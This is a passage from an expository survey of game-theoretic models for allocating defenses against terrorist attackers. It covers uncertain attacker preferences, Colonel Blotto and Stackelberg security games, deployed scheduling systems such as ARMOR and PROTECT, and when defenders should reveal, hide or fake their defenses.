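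In these runs, hedging against a nonstrategic attacker therefore means protecting fewer cities. It would justify money for smaller cities only if a nonstrategic attacker were likely to hit them and they were worth protecting. Even when all 47 areas are equally likely targets, 41 get nothing. Doubt about the attacker's rationality can't explain why those 41 areas received 70 percent of the real grants, at least if property loss is the right measure of what a city has at stake and protection is as weak as these runs assume.

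Terrorists may not care about property loss, though. In *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, Wang and Bier (2012) took the ten urban areas with the highest expected damage from terrorism and modeled an attacker who weighs several attributes of each. Analysts often struggle to quantify these weights, so they only rank the cities by how attractive they are to terrorists. Probabilistic inversion then finds a probability distribution over the weights that reproduces the rankings. The model also includes an "unobserved attribute", a random score for each city that represents whatever the defender has failed to think of.

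Wang and Bier tested the method on two hypothetical experts. One ranked Chicago, Los Angeles, New York, Houston and Boston highest and Philadelphia lowest. When the model included only property loss and population, the unobserved attribute received 40 percent of the weight, which suggests that these two attributes could not account for the ranking. Philadelphia received a relatively large share of the budget because of its population, and Houston received only a modest share. Adding air departures and bridge traffic cut the unobserved weight to 18 percent and brought the allocation much closer to the expert's ranking. For the other expert, the unobserved weight fell only from 31 to 24 percent, but the change still moved San Francisco ahead of Washington, as both the expert's ranking and the expected property losses implied. The exercise shows how to turn opinions into a budget and how to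 notice a missing attribute, but it provides no evidence about what real terrorists want because the experts were invented.

### What knowing the attacker is worth

Information about the attacker has value only if it changes what the defender does. Nikoofal and Gümüs, in *On the Value of Terrorist’s Private Information in Government’s Defensive Resource Allocation*, measure that value by how much the information improves the defender's expected result. They compare two things a government might learn: whether the attacker responds to defenses when choosing a target and, if not, which target the attacker prefers.

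The value of learning the attacker's preferred target first rises and then falls as the defender's budget grows, because a small budget leaves little money to redirect and a large one protects both targets anyway. Suppose two targets are worth 80 and 20, and the defender never spends more on a target than it is worth. The attacker wants the first target, but the defender thinks the chance of this is below 20 percent and so funds the second target first. With a budget of 10, the first target gets nothing, when it could have had all 10. With a budget of 50, it gets 30, when it could have had all 50. With a budget of 90, it gets 70, when it could have had 80. From 100 upward, both targets get the maximum and the information makes no difference.

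In most of their numerical comparisons, Nikoofal and Gümüs find that the defender gains more from knowing whether the attacker is strategic than from knowing which target the attacker prefers. A strategic attacker calls for a spread-out defense and an unresponsive one for a concentrated defense, so choosing the wrong one leads to large losses. Defenses can also steer a strategic attacker, but the defender can use this only if it knows the attacker is strategic. Knowing the preferred target can matter more in some cases, for example when both targets have similar, low values. The defender can then deter a strategic attacker with few resources, and the greater risk is not knowing which target an unresponsive attacker will choose.

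How often real attackers ignore defenses is a separate question. Nikoofal and Gümüs point out that New York, which the September 11 attackers struck, and Boston, where hijackers boarded planes, were among the cities that received the most federal security grants between 2000 and 2008. Most of that money came after the attacks, so it can't show that the hijackers disregarded strong defenses.

Wang argues that intelligence agencies should often prioritize learning what attackers can do over learning what they want. In Wang's model, an attack's success depends on the attacker's capability and on luck, in proportions that vary by target. Almost anyone might succeed with a homemade bomb at an undefended civilian site, but only a capable group could expect to succeed against a hardened military base. A defender who has little idea how capable the attacker is generally doesn't need to know the attacker's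 preferences precisely.

### Ranges instead of probabilities

One objection to all these models is that a probability distribution over a terrorist group's values is guesswork. *Estimating Conditional Probabilities of Terrorist Attacks* (2012) notes that analysts have little access to the adversary and know little about its preferences, so the numbers often come from expert opinion. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, criticize the common practice of assigning probabilities to attacks as if they were equipment failures, because terrorists gather information and study their options before deciding. Bier's model avoids that mistake because the probability of an attack changes with the defenses. It still needs a distribution over the attacker's values, and the two conflicting studies from 2008 suggest that even its shape may matter.

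One response is robust optimization, which needs no such distribution. The defender specifies only a range for each unknown quantity, then chooses the allocation whose worst outcome within those ranges is least bad. Nikoofal and Gümüs cite a 2012 model by Nikoofal and Zhuang that applies this approach to an attacker's private values. *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, by Qian, Haskell and Tambe, applies it to the attacker's willingness to take risks.

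In one version of the four-target illustration, the two sides value the targets differently. If the defender knows the attacker's values exactly, it can hold the expected loss to 23, but a small error in estimating them may raise the loss to 87. To guard against errors of up to 10 percent either way in each estimate, the defender can spend 1.10 on A, 0.79 on B and 0.10 on C, which makes A the attacker's best choice throughout that range. The expected loss is then about 27, less than 4 above the loss with exact knowledge.

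The expected loss rises quickly as the estimates get less accurate. If they could be wrong by 50 percent, steering the attacker to A in the same way would leave an expected loss of 48. Equalizing the defender's own losses across targets instead limits the loss to 49, whatever the attacker wants. Wang reports the same tendency in probabilistic models, where the best allocation depends more on the defender's own values when the defender knows less about the attacker's goals.

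## Random allocation when defenses are hidden or cannot be divided

A defender doesn't need to randomize if protection can be divided finely and has diminishing returns. But a guard, patrol boat or search dog can be in only one place at a time. The defender can often reduce the expected loss by choosing that place at random, as long as the attacker can't see the choice before striking.

### One guard and two targets

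In an invented example, one guard protects two targets that are worth 3 and 1 to both sides. An attack fails at the guarded target and succeeds at the other. Suppose the guard stands at the first target with probability *q* and at the second otherwise, and the attacker knows *q* but not where the guard is today. The defender's expected loss is then

3(1 − *q*) if the attacker strikes the first target, and

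*q* if the attacker strikes the second.

Increasing *q* lowers the first expected loss and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Setting 3(1 − *q*) = *q* gives *q* = 3/4 and an expected loss of 0.75.

| Guard's plan | Loss if the first target is attacked | Loss if the second is attacked | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always at the second | 3 | 0 | 3 |
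| Coin toss | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| At the first three times in four | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the two sides choose simultaneously, the attacker also has to randomize. If the attacker strikes the first target with probability *r*, the defender's expected loss is 1 − *r* when the guard is there and 3*r* when the guard is at the second. The attacker makes these losses equal by choosing *r* = 1/4, and so strikes the less valuable target with probability 3/4. The guard's best plan and the expected loss don't change.

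If the attacker can see the guard before striking, the lottery does worse than keeping the guard at the first target every day. The lottery's loss is 1 on days when the guard is at the first target and 3 on other days, for an average of 1.5, while the loss with a fixed guard is always 1.

### Colonel Blotto and General Lotto

Two families of models use random allocation. In Colonel Blotto games, both sides split their budgets across several battlefields at the same time, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. These games suit an attacker who also has many units to distribute. In Stackelberg security games, the attacker strikes a single target after learning how likely the defender is to protect each one.

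A fixed plan fails in the classic Blotto game. Suppose each side has one unit of force to divide among three equally valuable battlefields. If one side always sends a third to each, the other can send half to each of two battlefields and win both. Any other fixed division can also be beaten, because the opponent can abandon the battlefield with the largest force and win the other two with larger forces. Afiouni, Černý and colleagues (2025) observe in *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* that both players want either to just win a battlefield or to lose it badly, since any force beyond what is needed to win is wasted.

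In equilibrium, the force that each side sends to each battlefield is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 2/3. A force of *x* therefore wins with probability 1.5*x*, and is certain to win if *x* is 2/3 or more. Each side has a total force of 1, so neither side can win more than 1.5 of the three battlefields on average, however it divides its force.

The three random amounts must also add up to 1 every time. One way to do this is to pick a number *t* at random between 0 and 1/3, send *t* to one of the first two battlefields and *t* + 1/3 to the other, and toss a coin to decide which gets which. The third battlefield gets the remainder, 2/3 − 2*t*. The possible allocations lie along two lines. Weinstein's *Two Notes on the Blotto Game* also presents a one-dimensional solution, whereas the allocations in the classic solutions spread over an area.

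Unequal budgets make the problem harder. In 2006, Brian Roberson found the equilibrium payoffs and the best distribution of force at each battlefield when forces are finely divisible, according to *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024).

In the General Lotto game, each side must keep to its budget only on average, so it can treat each battlefield separately. Bichler and Ghosh (2026) give the solution in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*. Suppose the stronger side has a budget of 1, the weaker side has a budget of *b*, and the battlefield values *v* add up to 1. The stronger side sends each battlefield a random amount between 0 and 2*v*. The weaker side sends nothing with probability 1 − *b*, and otherwise sends a random amount from the same range.

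Against the stronger side's plan, a force of *y* wins a battlefield with probability *y*/2*v* and so gains *y*/2 on average, whatever the battlefield is worth. The weaker side, with a budget of *b*, can therefore expect to gain at most *b*/2. An attacker with half the defender's budget can expect to take a quarter of the total value by leaving each battlefield alone half the time and otherwise drawing its force from the same distribution as the defender.

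A player who drew the Lotto amounts independently would sometimes exceed the budget. To turn them into a Blotto strategy, the player has to link the draws so that they always add up to the budget. Earlier research showed that this is possible only if no battlefield is worth more than *b*/2. With ten equal battlefields, for example, the weaker side needs at least a fifth of the stronger side's budget. When this condition holds, Bichler and Ghosh can compute an exact equilibrium in time proportional to the number of battlefields. Otherwise, they can still efficiently compute an approximate equilibrium for any budgets and any values on which the two sides agree, which nobody had done before.

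Bichler and Ghosh show that rounding all the amounts to a grid and solving the rounded game can fail, however fine the grid is. In their example with two battlefields, one player can gain a twelfth of the total value by choosing an amount between the grid points.

Indivisible units raise a different difficulty, the number of possible allocations. Twenty units can be divided among ten battlefields in about ten million ways. Fast algorithms still exist when one side's gain is the other's loss. *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (Pollatos and Kontogiannis, 2026) proves that without this condition the general problem is PPAD-hard, which computer scientists regard as strong evidence that no fast method exists. The result holds even with two battlefields, if payoffs can rise in several steps as a player commits more force. Games in which attacker and defender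 value targets differently may therefore be much harder to solve, although the paper also identifies a class of them that remains manageable.

Afiouni and colleagues study a version closer to guarding a set of sites. Only the defender distributes units, the two sides then play a further game at each site, and the defender's score is its worst result at any site. An equilibrium always exists and can be found quickly with linear programming, a standard optimization method. If both sides distribute indivisible units, there may be no equilibrium under this worst-site rule.

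### Stackelberg security games

In a security game, the defender commits to a random schedule, and the attacker learns the odds but not what is chosen on a given day. This assumption is plausible for an attacker who watches a site for a long time. James Butts, then a senior law enforcement official at Los Angeles airports, said in Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008) that terrorists may spend 18 to 36 months studying a target.

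The defender's plan consists of coverage probabilities, *c*ᵢ being the chance that target *i* has protection when the attack comes. If *m* guards can each protect one target, these probabilities can add up to at most *m*. When an attack on a covered target gains nothing, the attacker expects *a*ᵢ(1 − *c*ᵢ) from target *i*. As with divisible money, the defender of a zero-sum game should reduce the best targets to a common level *W*, which requires

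*c*ᵢ = 1 − *W*/*a*ᵢ.

Suppose two guards protect the four targets from the earlier illustration, worth 100, 60, 30 and 10. The coverage probabilities for A, B and C must add up to 2, which gives *W* = 16.7. D is worth less than that, so it gets no guard. Guards cover A 83 percent of the time, B 72 percent and C 44 percent. Over 18 days, they would on average spend ten days at A and B, five at A and C, and three at B and C, in random order. If they always stood at A and B, the attacker would strike C and the defender would lose 30.

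When the two sides value the targets differently, or when a failed attack still brings losses or gains, the defender can solve one linear program for each target. Each program finds the coverage that gives the defender the best result while keeping that target the attacker's first choice. The defender then uses the coverage with the best result among all the programs. The standard solution assumes that an indifferent attacker chooses the target the defender prefers.

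Real schedules add further constraints. For example, an air marshal can't cover two flights that leave at the same time. *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues, 2017) shows that in air marshal scheduling and airport screening, even finding a good approximate solution can be computationally hard. In the paper's experiments, a faster method cut computing time by a factor of up to 1,000 but lowered solution quality by about 5 percent.

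### Airports, flights and harbors

The Los Angeles airport police began using a program called ARMOR in August 2007. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, explain that it randomizes road checkpoints and dog patrols and lets officers override the schedule. The Federal Air Marshal Service has used a related program, IRIS, since 2009, according to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016). The Coast Guard introduced a third, PROTECT, in Boston in April 2011. It was later used in New York, Los Angeles and Houston, according to Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016).

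It is difficult to tell whether any of these systems prevented an attack. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, point out that measuring deterrence would require knowing how many attacks did not happen. Switching a system on and off on different days would be impractical at best and possibly unethical. *Security Applications* (2009) makes the same point about controlled experiments with ARMOR and IRIS.

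Taylor and colleagues therefore assembled indirect evidence about ARMOR. In the game-theoretic model, three dogs on an ARMOR schedule protected the airport better than six whose locations were chosen with equal probability. In laboratory games, paid volunteers played attackers trying to steal gold from pirates. ARMOR's schedules protected the gold better than equal-probability schedules in every condition, whether the volunteers could observe the defense perfectly or not at all. The model comparison assumes that the attacker is rational and has particular values. The laboratory games don't assume rationality, but volunteers may behave differently from terrorists.

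The airport's own records provide less evidence. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR checkpoints turned up firearms and led to five arrests, but Taylor and colleagues give no comparable figure for the old system. Under that system, the police kept one checkpoint in place all day and moved it in a fixed sequence that an observer could learn. A larger budget allowed them to introduce multiple checkpoints at about the same time as ARMOR, so a rise in arrests couldn't be credited to randomization alone. The police were satisfied enough to keep using ARMOR for ten years, according to *AI for Social Impact* (2020).

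The evidence for PROTECT is somewhat better because the Coast Guard allowed a comparison of its patrols before and after adopting the program. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) reports that Boston's patrols had followed a weekly pattern, with few on one day and many on another, and had not consistently favored the most valuable areas. Afterwards the pattern disappeared and the more valuable areas got more visits throughout the week. These data show that the program changed the patrols as intended, but they don't show how attackers responded.

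A Coast Guard team that plays the part of terrorists judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also reported more illicit activity in the port, where no reports had been documented before, although there were no more boats or crews than before. But the team had influenced the design of PROTECT and given the crews better guidance on how to patrol. Its judgment was therefore not independent, and the extra reports may be due as much to the guidance as to the schedule.

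The random schedules also puzzled the people who had to follow them. One user complained that no patrol had started at 4:00 a.m. or 4:00 p.m. in 60 days. But if each day's patrol is equally likely to start at any of 24 hours, about two of those hours will go unused over 60 days on average.

The closest thing to a controlled trial took place on Los Angeles Metro trains, where officers are often delayed or called away. *Game-Theoretic Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty and a Case Study* presents a system that updates an officer's schedule after such interruptions, which made possible some of the first controlled field experiments on security games.

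### Attackers who do not optimize

The main objection to these models is that real attackers don't calculate each target's expected value and choose the highest. They may misjudge the odds, favor familiar targets or dislike risk.

In a zero-sum game, such attackers can do no more harm than the defender has already planned for. With the two guards in the illustration, the expected loss is at most 16.7, and an attacker who mistakenly chooses D gains only 10. But the defender may miss a chance to do better by exploiting the attacker's mistakes.

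PROTECT uses a quantal response model to try to take that chance. In this model, the attacker chooses better targets more often but not always. The probability of attacking a target is proportional to e^(λ*u*), where *u* is the attacker's expected gain there. An attacker with λ = 0 is equally likely to choose any target, and one with a very high λ almost always picks the best target. An and colleagues judged that values of λ between 0.5 and 4 were realistic for Boston and designed the schedule for 1.5, which gave the best average result over that range.

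In the example with one guard, if λ is 1.5, the guard should stand at the first target 84 percent of the time instead of 75 percent. The attacker then strikes the second target only 63 percent of the time, even though that target offers the larger expected gain, and the expected loss falls from 0.75 to 0.71. But if the attacker is perfectly rational, the expected loss rises to 0.84.

In simulations based on the port of Boston, An and colleagues found that the quantal response schedule did better than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker at every value of λ they considered realistic. Its advantage grew when patrols failed to follow the plan exactly. When coverage could be off by up to 10 or 20 percentage points, the quantal response schedule did better at every value they tested. A schedule designed for a perfectly rational attacker leaves several targets equally exposed, so an error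 is likely to weaken one of them. The simulated attackers followed the quantal response model, so the results are not evidence that terrorists do. An and colleagues cite separate experiments in which the model predicted human choices in security games better than competing models did.

Quantal response also leaves out learning. Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Bounded Rationality Models of the Adversary in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, propose a model called SHARP in which attackers respond to the success or failure of their own past attacks. SHARP also accounts for attackers having seen only some kinds of target.

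When the two sides value outcomes differently, misjudging the attacker can harm the defender much more. Qian and colleagues give an example with one guard and two targets. The attacker gains 1 by succeeding at the first target, gains 2 by succeeding at the second, and loses 1 if caught at either. The standard solution guards the first target 40 percent of the time and the second 60 percent, which makes the attacker's expected gain 0.2 at both. The model assumes that the attacker will then choose the second target, which the defender prefers. But an attacker who dislikes risk will choose the first, where the gain is smaller but more likely.

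Suppose the defender gains 1 from stopping an attack at either target, and loses 100 if an attack on the first succeeds and 1 if an attack on the second does. The standard solution then gives the defender an expected loss of 59.6 against a risk-averse attacker. Always guarding the first target would limit the loss to 1.

This risk is realistic. Qian and colleagues cite studies that found terrorist groups, including al Qaeda, to be risk-averse. Their robust plan allows for every possible degree of risk aversion. In tests with 50 targets and simulated attackers, it did better than the standard solution and two other cautious strategies, both in the worst case and when the attacker chose at random among the targets that a risk-averse attacker might prefer. The advantage shrank as the two sides' interests became more opposed and disappeared in zero-sum games.

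### When attacks repeat

Randomization is not always necessary when a conflict has several rounds. In *Sequential Majoritarian Blotto Games*, Klumpp and Konrad (2018) study two sides with fixed budgets who fight one battle after another until one has won a majority. Spending more on a battle raises the chance of winning it without guaranteeing it. If the returns to spending diminish fast enough, both sides spend the same share of their budgets on every battle, whatever happened in the earlier ones. This differs from Colonel Blotto because a slightly larger force no longer wins outright, and each side sees the results so far before committing more.

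Repeated attacks can also undermine the assumption that covering a target makes it less attractive. *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) models an attacker who strikes several times and removes a target with each success. In every round, the defender sets new coverage probabilities and the attacker sees them. A successful attack gives the attacker an immediate gain but ends any future gains from that target. If those future gains exceed the difference in immediate payoff between success and failure, the attacker would rather strike the target when it is covered, because the target will probably survive to be attacked later.

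Coverage then protects the target but no longer deters attacks on it. In an example with three targets and two rounds, Iqbal and colleagues find that when the weight the players give to the second round reaches a threshold, the defender abandons the target that would get the most protection if only the first round mattered, and leaves part of the budget unused. The method is practical only for small problems, because the number of possible sets of surviving targets doubles with each added target.

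## Whether to reveal, hide or fake defenses

A defender with only one guard benefits from hiding where the guard is standing, because the guard can't be everywhere. But in the model by Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, where money can be divided finely, the defender does at least as well by publishing its allocation as by keeping it secret.

In Bier's proof, a defender who moves first can publish the same allocation it would have chosen in secret. The defender loses nothing by doing so, because a rational attacker would have guessed that allocation anyway. If a different allocation would lead the attacker to a less damaging target, the defender can publish that one instead.

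The gain from revealing the allocation can be large when the two sides value targets differently. In one version of the four-target illustration, the attacker values A most but the defender would lose more at B or C. If the allocation is secret, the defender still chooses the minmax allocation, and the attacker strikes A with a probability of 60 percent, B with 24 percent and C with 16 percent. The defender's expected loss is 42. If the defender instead shifts a tiny amount of money to make A the attacker's clear favorite and publishes the allocation, the expected loss falls to 23. The shift would achieve nothing in secret because the attacker couldn't respond to it.

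Bier lists several limits to this result. It requires defenses that are divisible and have diminishing returns. If air marshals were divisible, putting a fraction of one on every flight might be better than hiding which flights have one. The attacker must also learn nothing about the targets from how they are defended and, unlike some hackers, must not prefer a target because it is well defended. A defender who has already spent badly and left the most valuable targets exposed may also prefer to keep its defenses secret.

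### When spending gives a weakness away

Defenders usually know more than attackers about their own sites' weaknesses. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, studies the dilemma this creates. Spending more on a weak site reduces the loss if it is attacked, but may also reveal to the attacker that the site is weak.

Powell treats this as a signaling game, in which one side has private information and acts first, and the other draws conclusions from the action. The defender "pools" if it allocates its money the same way regardless of how vulnerable each site is, so the attacker learns nothing from the spending. Powell finds that the defender generally pools if an extra dollar does no more good at a more vulnerable site than at a less vulnerable one. If it does more good at the more vulnerable site, the need to protect that site may outweigh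 the need for secrecy.

In an invented example, a defender has 2 units to spend on a laboratory and a depot, each worth 100 to both sides. If the defender spends nothing, an attack on the depot succeeds 70 percent of the time, and an attack on the laboratory succeeds 40 percent of the time if the building is sound and always if it has a hidden flaw. The attacker thinks the flaw is 50 percent likely. At either site, the first unit of spending lowers the chance of success by 25 percentage points and the second by another 9, whether or not the laboratory has the flaw.

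| Defender's policy | Expected loss with the flaw | Expected loss without it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend according to the weakness | 66 | 36 | 51 |
| Always spend 1 unit on each site | 60 | 30 | 45 |

Under the first policy, the defender spends 1.9 units on a flawed laboratory and 0.1 on a sound one, so the attacker can tell whether the laboratory is flawed. Under the second policy, the attacker sees the same spending in both cases and expects a 45 percent chance of success at either site, so choosing by coin toss is as good as any other method. If the defender then moved money to a flawed laboratory, this would reveal the flaw and raise the expected loss from 60 to 66.

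Now suppose that half a unit would repair the flaw completely. The defender should repair it, even if the work reveals the flaw to the attacker. Putting almost all the remaining money into the depot then limits the expected loss to 39, compared with 60 if the defender leaves the flaw alone and spends 1 unit on each site to avoid drawing attention.

Spending can also reveal what a defender values. Bier suggests that if an attacker wants to destroy whatever the defender values most, the defender might hide its spending or protect some worthless assets to mislead the attacker.

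### Telling the public about weaknesses

Secrecy also keeps information from people who could help. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, argue that a government should often release information if the rest of society can make better use of it than terrorists can. In their survey of 186 US homeland security officials, 67 percent said the use of "sensitive but unclassified" labels had increased since 2000, and only five people said it had decreased.

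One of their examples is the fingerprint system that the United States uses to stop known terrorists at the border. Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja used published data on fingerprint readers to show that terrorists could evade the system by reducing the quality of their prints. They also found that taking more fingerprints from anyone whose prints were poor would counter this, even if terrorists knew exactly how the system operates.

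Publicity can also put pressure on owners who wouldn't bear the full cost of an attack. If terrorists release toxic gas from a chemical plant, the owner pays for repairs but probably not for all the medical care and cleanup in the surrounding area, and so has too little reason to protect the plant. Shapiro and Siegel report that public audits of security at nuclear power stations helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards. The argument for publicity is weaker for a flaw that nobody can fix soon, because publishing it helps the attacker without leading to a repair.

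### Hidden patrols and hidden missiles

Hiding the size of a force can also help. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues consider a police station that has one or two patrol units, with equal probability. Districts A and B are each worth 12 to both sides, and district C is worth 2. A patrol stops any attack in the district it covers.

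If the police reveal how many units they have and how likely each district is to be covered, the expected loss is 6 with one unit and 1.5 with two. With two units, they have to leave A and B each uncovered one time in eight to give C some protection. If they instead always show one unit and keep any second unit in plain clothes, the attacker can't tell whether there is a second and still expects to gain 3 at A or B, more than C is worth. When the police have two units, they can therefore leave C uncovered and cover A and B completely, which reduces the loss to zero. With one unit the loss is still 6, so secrecy lowers the average from 3.75 to 3.

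This doesn't contradict Bier's result, because here the attacker doesn't know the defender's resources. Guo and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game, hiding units in this way is never worse for the defender than publishing the schedule. In other games it can be worse. For example, if catching an attacker in C is worth 8 to the police, two units on a published schedule can draw the attacker there and give the police an expected gain of 0.5.

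The value of secrecy depends heavily on whether the attacker suspects anything. In *A Two-Sided Optimization for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005) plan where to station missile interceptors before an attack. Their basic model assumes that the attacker knows where the interceptors are, and other versions restrict what each side knows to measure the value of secrecy. Guo and colleagues object that the attacker in this work doesn't know the defender can hide anything, and so has no reason to revise its beliefs.

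The warehouse illustration shows how much this assumption can matter. With visible shutters, the owner's lowest expected loss was $60,000. If the owner secretly installs the heavy shutter at A, a burglar who sees no shutters and suspects nothing will go to A, and the expected loss is only $20,000. A burglar who knows that the owner has a hidden shutter somewhere will consider B as well. The owner then has to choose the location at random, and the expected loss is about $56,800, so secrecy saves only about $3,200 instead of $40,000.

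### Bluffing and lying

Zhuang and Bier found in a one-period model that a defender with private information can do better by hiding or lying than by telling the truth. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) extended this to repeated attacks. In each period, the defender pays either for patrols, which last one period, or for permanent defenses, which keep half their effect in the next. The defender then tells the truth about this choice at no cost, says nothing at a cost of 1, or lies at a cost of 2.

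The attacker can learn twice in each period, first from the announcement and then from the result of any attack. In one example, the attacker starts out 90 percent sure that the defender is ordinary rather than strong. An ordinary defender's patrols let a third of attacks succeed, while a strong defender's let a fifth succeed. The attacker's confidence that the defender is ordinary falls to 88 percent after a failed attack and rises to just under 94 percent after a successful one.

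If an attack succeeds, the attacker gains 20 and the defender loses 20. If an attack costs the attacker 2, the attacker strikes regardless of what the defender says, so the defender has no reason to hide anything. The defender also tells the truth if an attack costs 8, because the attacker then never strikes.

Secrecy matters at intermediate costs. At a cost of 6, the strong defender stays silent in the first period to distinguish itself from the ordinary one, which copies it a third of the time. The attacker always strikes a defender who speaks and strikes a silent one 85 percent of the time. Silence therefore gives an ordinary defender a 15 percent chance of avoiding an expected loss of 6.7. This benefit is worth 1, exactly the cost of silence.

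A defender can gain by lying when defenders differ in their costs. Suppose an attack costs 8 and patrols cost more in places where voters dislike them. A defender in such a place builds permanent defenses but claims to have patrols, which would stop more attacks. The attacker believes the claim because most defenders who make it are telling the truth. The attacker discovers the lie by the next period, but by then the new defenses and what remains of the old ones are together enough to deter an attack. If the attacker never learns what the defender built, the lie can work in both periods at some attack costs.

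Zhuang and colleagues found it hard to produce cases of secrecy or deception in their model, although both are common in practice. They suspect this is partly because the model assumes fully rational players.

A bluff must be rare enough that the other side still takes it seriously. *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games* (Paarporn and Brown, 2022) studies a player whose budget may be high or low and who commits in advance to a policy for announcing it. The rival then decides how much force to buy. Suppose the budget is equally likely to be 1.2 or 0.5, and the rival's costs make competing worthwhile only if the expected budget is below 1. With no announcement, the expected budget is 0.85, so the rival competes. The best policy is to claim a high budget whenever it is true and 40 percent of the time when it isn't. The expected budget given the claim is then exactly 1,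 so the rival stays out whenever the claim is made, which is 70 percent of the time. For some budgets and costs, the best policy nearly doubles the player's payoff.

In *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games*, Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues apply a similar idea to a defender who assigns guards at random and then reveals part of the result. Suppose nine air marshals protect 20 equally important flights. If the attacker targets an unguarded flight, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 2. If the flight is guarded, the attacker loses 1 and the defender gains 1. Each flight has a 45 percent chance of having a marshal, so the attacker expects to gain 0.1 and attacks, and the defender expects to lose 0.65.

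Now the captain of the flight that the attacker boards announces that a marshal is present whenever this is true, and also about 82 percent of the time when it is false. The attacker knows this policy. The announcement comes 90 percent of the time, and a marshal is on board in half of those cases, so the attacker expects no gain from attacking after an announcement and, by assumption, gives up. In the other 10 percent of cases, the captain says nothing and the attacker strikes an unguarded flight. The defender's expected loss falls to 0.2, while the attacker's expected gain is still 0.1. This method can't help in a zero-sum game, because there is no outcome that both sides want to avoid.

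### Decoys

Decoys work when an attacker can't tell which targets are valuable. Bier gives the example of honeypots, computers that appear to hold something valuable but don't. If a company hides one real server among nine identical fakes, an intruder who can attack only one machine has a 10 percent chance of finding the real one. The fakes are useful only while they are convincing and cost less than protecting the real server equally well.

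A honeypot can also serve as an alarm. Employees have no reason to use it, so anyone who does is probably an intruder. Xu and colleagues note that a defender may even want to encourage an attack on a fake target if catching the attacker is valuable enough.

### When probing is cheap

Many of these results depend on the attacker having only one chance, or on each attempt requiring substantial resources. Zhuang and colleagues point out that attackers of computer systems often probe a system repeatedly before they succeed. An AI agent can reduce the work this takes by searching public records, scanning exposed machines and testing them for known flaws without a person directing each step.

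In the laboratory illustration, the defender should no longer pool if the attacker can probe cheaply. Suppose the attacker can buy a reliable test that reveals whether the laboratory has the unrepairable flaw. If the defender has spent 1 unit on each site, an attacker who buys the test strikes the laboratory when it is flawed and the depot when it isn't, which raises the attacker's average gain from 45 to 60. The test is therefore worth buying at any price below 15. If the attacker will learn about the flaw anyway, the defender does better to spend according to the weakness, which gives an average loss of 51.

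An attacker can also test a defender by attacking repeatedly, but this is slow. In the example from Zhuang and colleagues, if the defender is strong and its defenses stay the same, the attacker would need roughly 100 attempts, on average, to go from 90 percent sure that the defender is ordinary to 90 percent sure that it is strong. Nobody would do this at a cost of 6 per attempt, but it may be practical if each attempt costs almost nothing. However, an attacker with such low costs would strike either kind of defender, so it may have little use for the answer.

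The captain's announcements would become harmful if an attacker could board one flight after another and leave without risk. The attacker would wait for a captain who said nothing, which would take ten flights on average, and would then know that no marshal was on board. The defender would lose 2, instead of the 0.65 it expected to lose with no announcements.

Even when probing is easy, it doesn't reveal every secret. An attacker can't try every possible value of a long, randomly chosen encryption key. If the defender picks a guard's position at random each day, an attacker who sees it today learns little about where the guard will be tomorrow. Probing a physical site can also remain risky, because someone who keeps testing the doors of an airport may be arrested. The secrets most at risk are lasting flaws that an attacker can test for from a distance. For these flaws, Shapiro and Siegel's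 case for disclosure is stronger if a repair is available, because secrecy may delay the repair more than it delays the attacker.

The value of decoys depends on what the defender does after an intruder triggers one. With one real server and nine fakes, an intruder who is permanently stopped at the first fake succeeds only 10 percent of the time, however little effort an attempt takes. If the defender only disconnects the intruder, who can then return and avoid the fakes already found, the intruder will reach the real server within ten visits. Rearranging the machines after each alarm keeps the chance at 10 percent per visit, but the intruder still has a 90 percent chance of finding the real server within 22 visits.

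## How separate efforts add up: weakest link, best shot and summation

In all the models above, a single defender decides how to protect everything. Often, though, protection depends on several people who each decide how much of their own effort to contribute, and the result depends on how their efforts combine. This problem arises even without an attacker, and the standard example is a flood.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the example in 1983. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks describes the setting as a low-lying island named Anarchia, where each householder builds the stretch of sea wall along their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods the whole island, so nobody gains by building higher than the neighbor with the lowest wall.

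Hirshleifer compared this rule with two others. If contributor *i* makes an effort of *x*ᵢ, the shared level of protection *X* is

- *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ under summation;
- *X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) under the weakest-link rule;
- *X* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) under the best-shot rule.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three with city walls. A wall's strength may depend on the total work that goes into it or on its height at the lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest may matter.

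### Two contributors with different stakes

Varian works out what two contributors will do if each considers only their own interests. Contributor *i* gains *v*ᵢ if the protection works and pays *c*ᵢ for each unit of effort. The probability *P*(*X*) that the protection works rises with *X*, with diminishing returns. Each contributor therefore maximizes

*v*ᵢ*P*(*X*) − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ.

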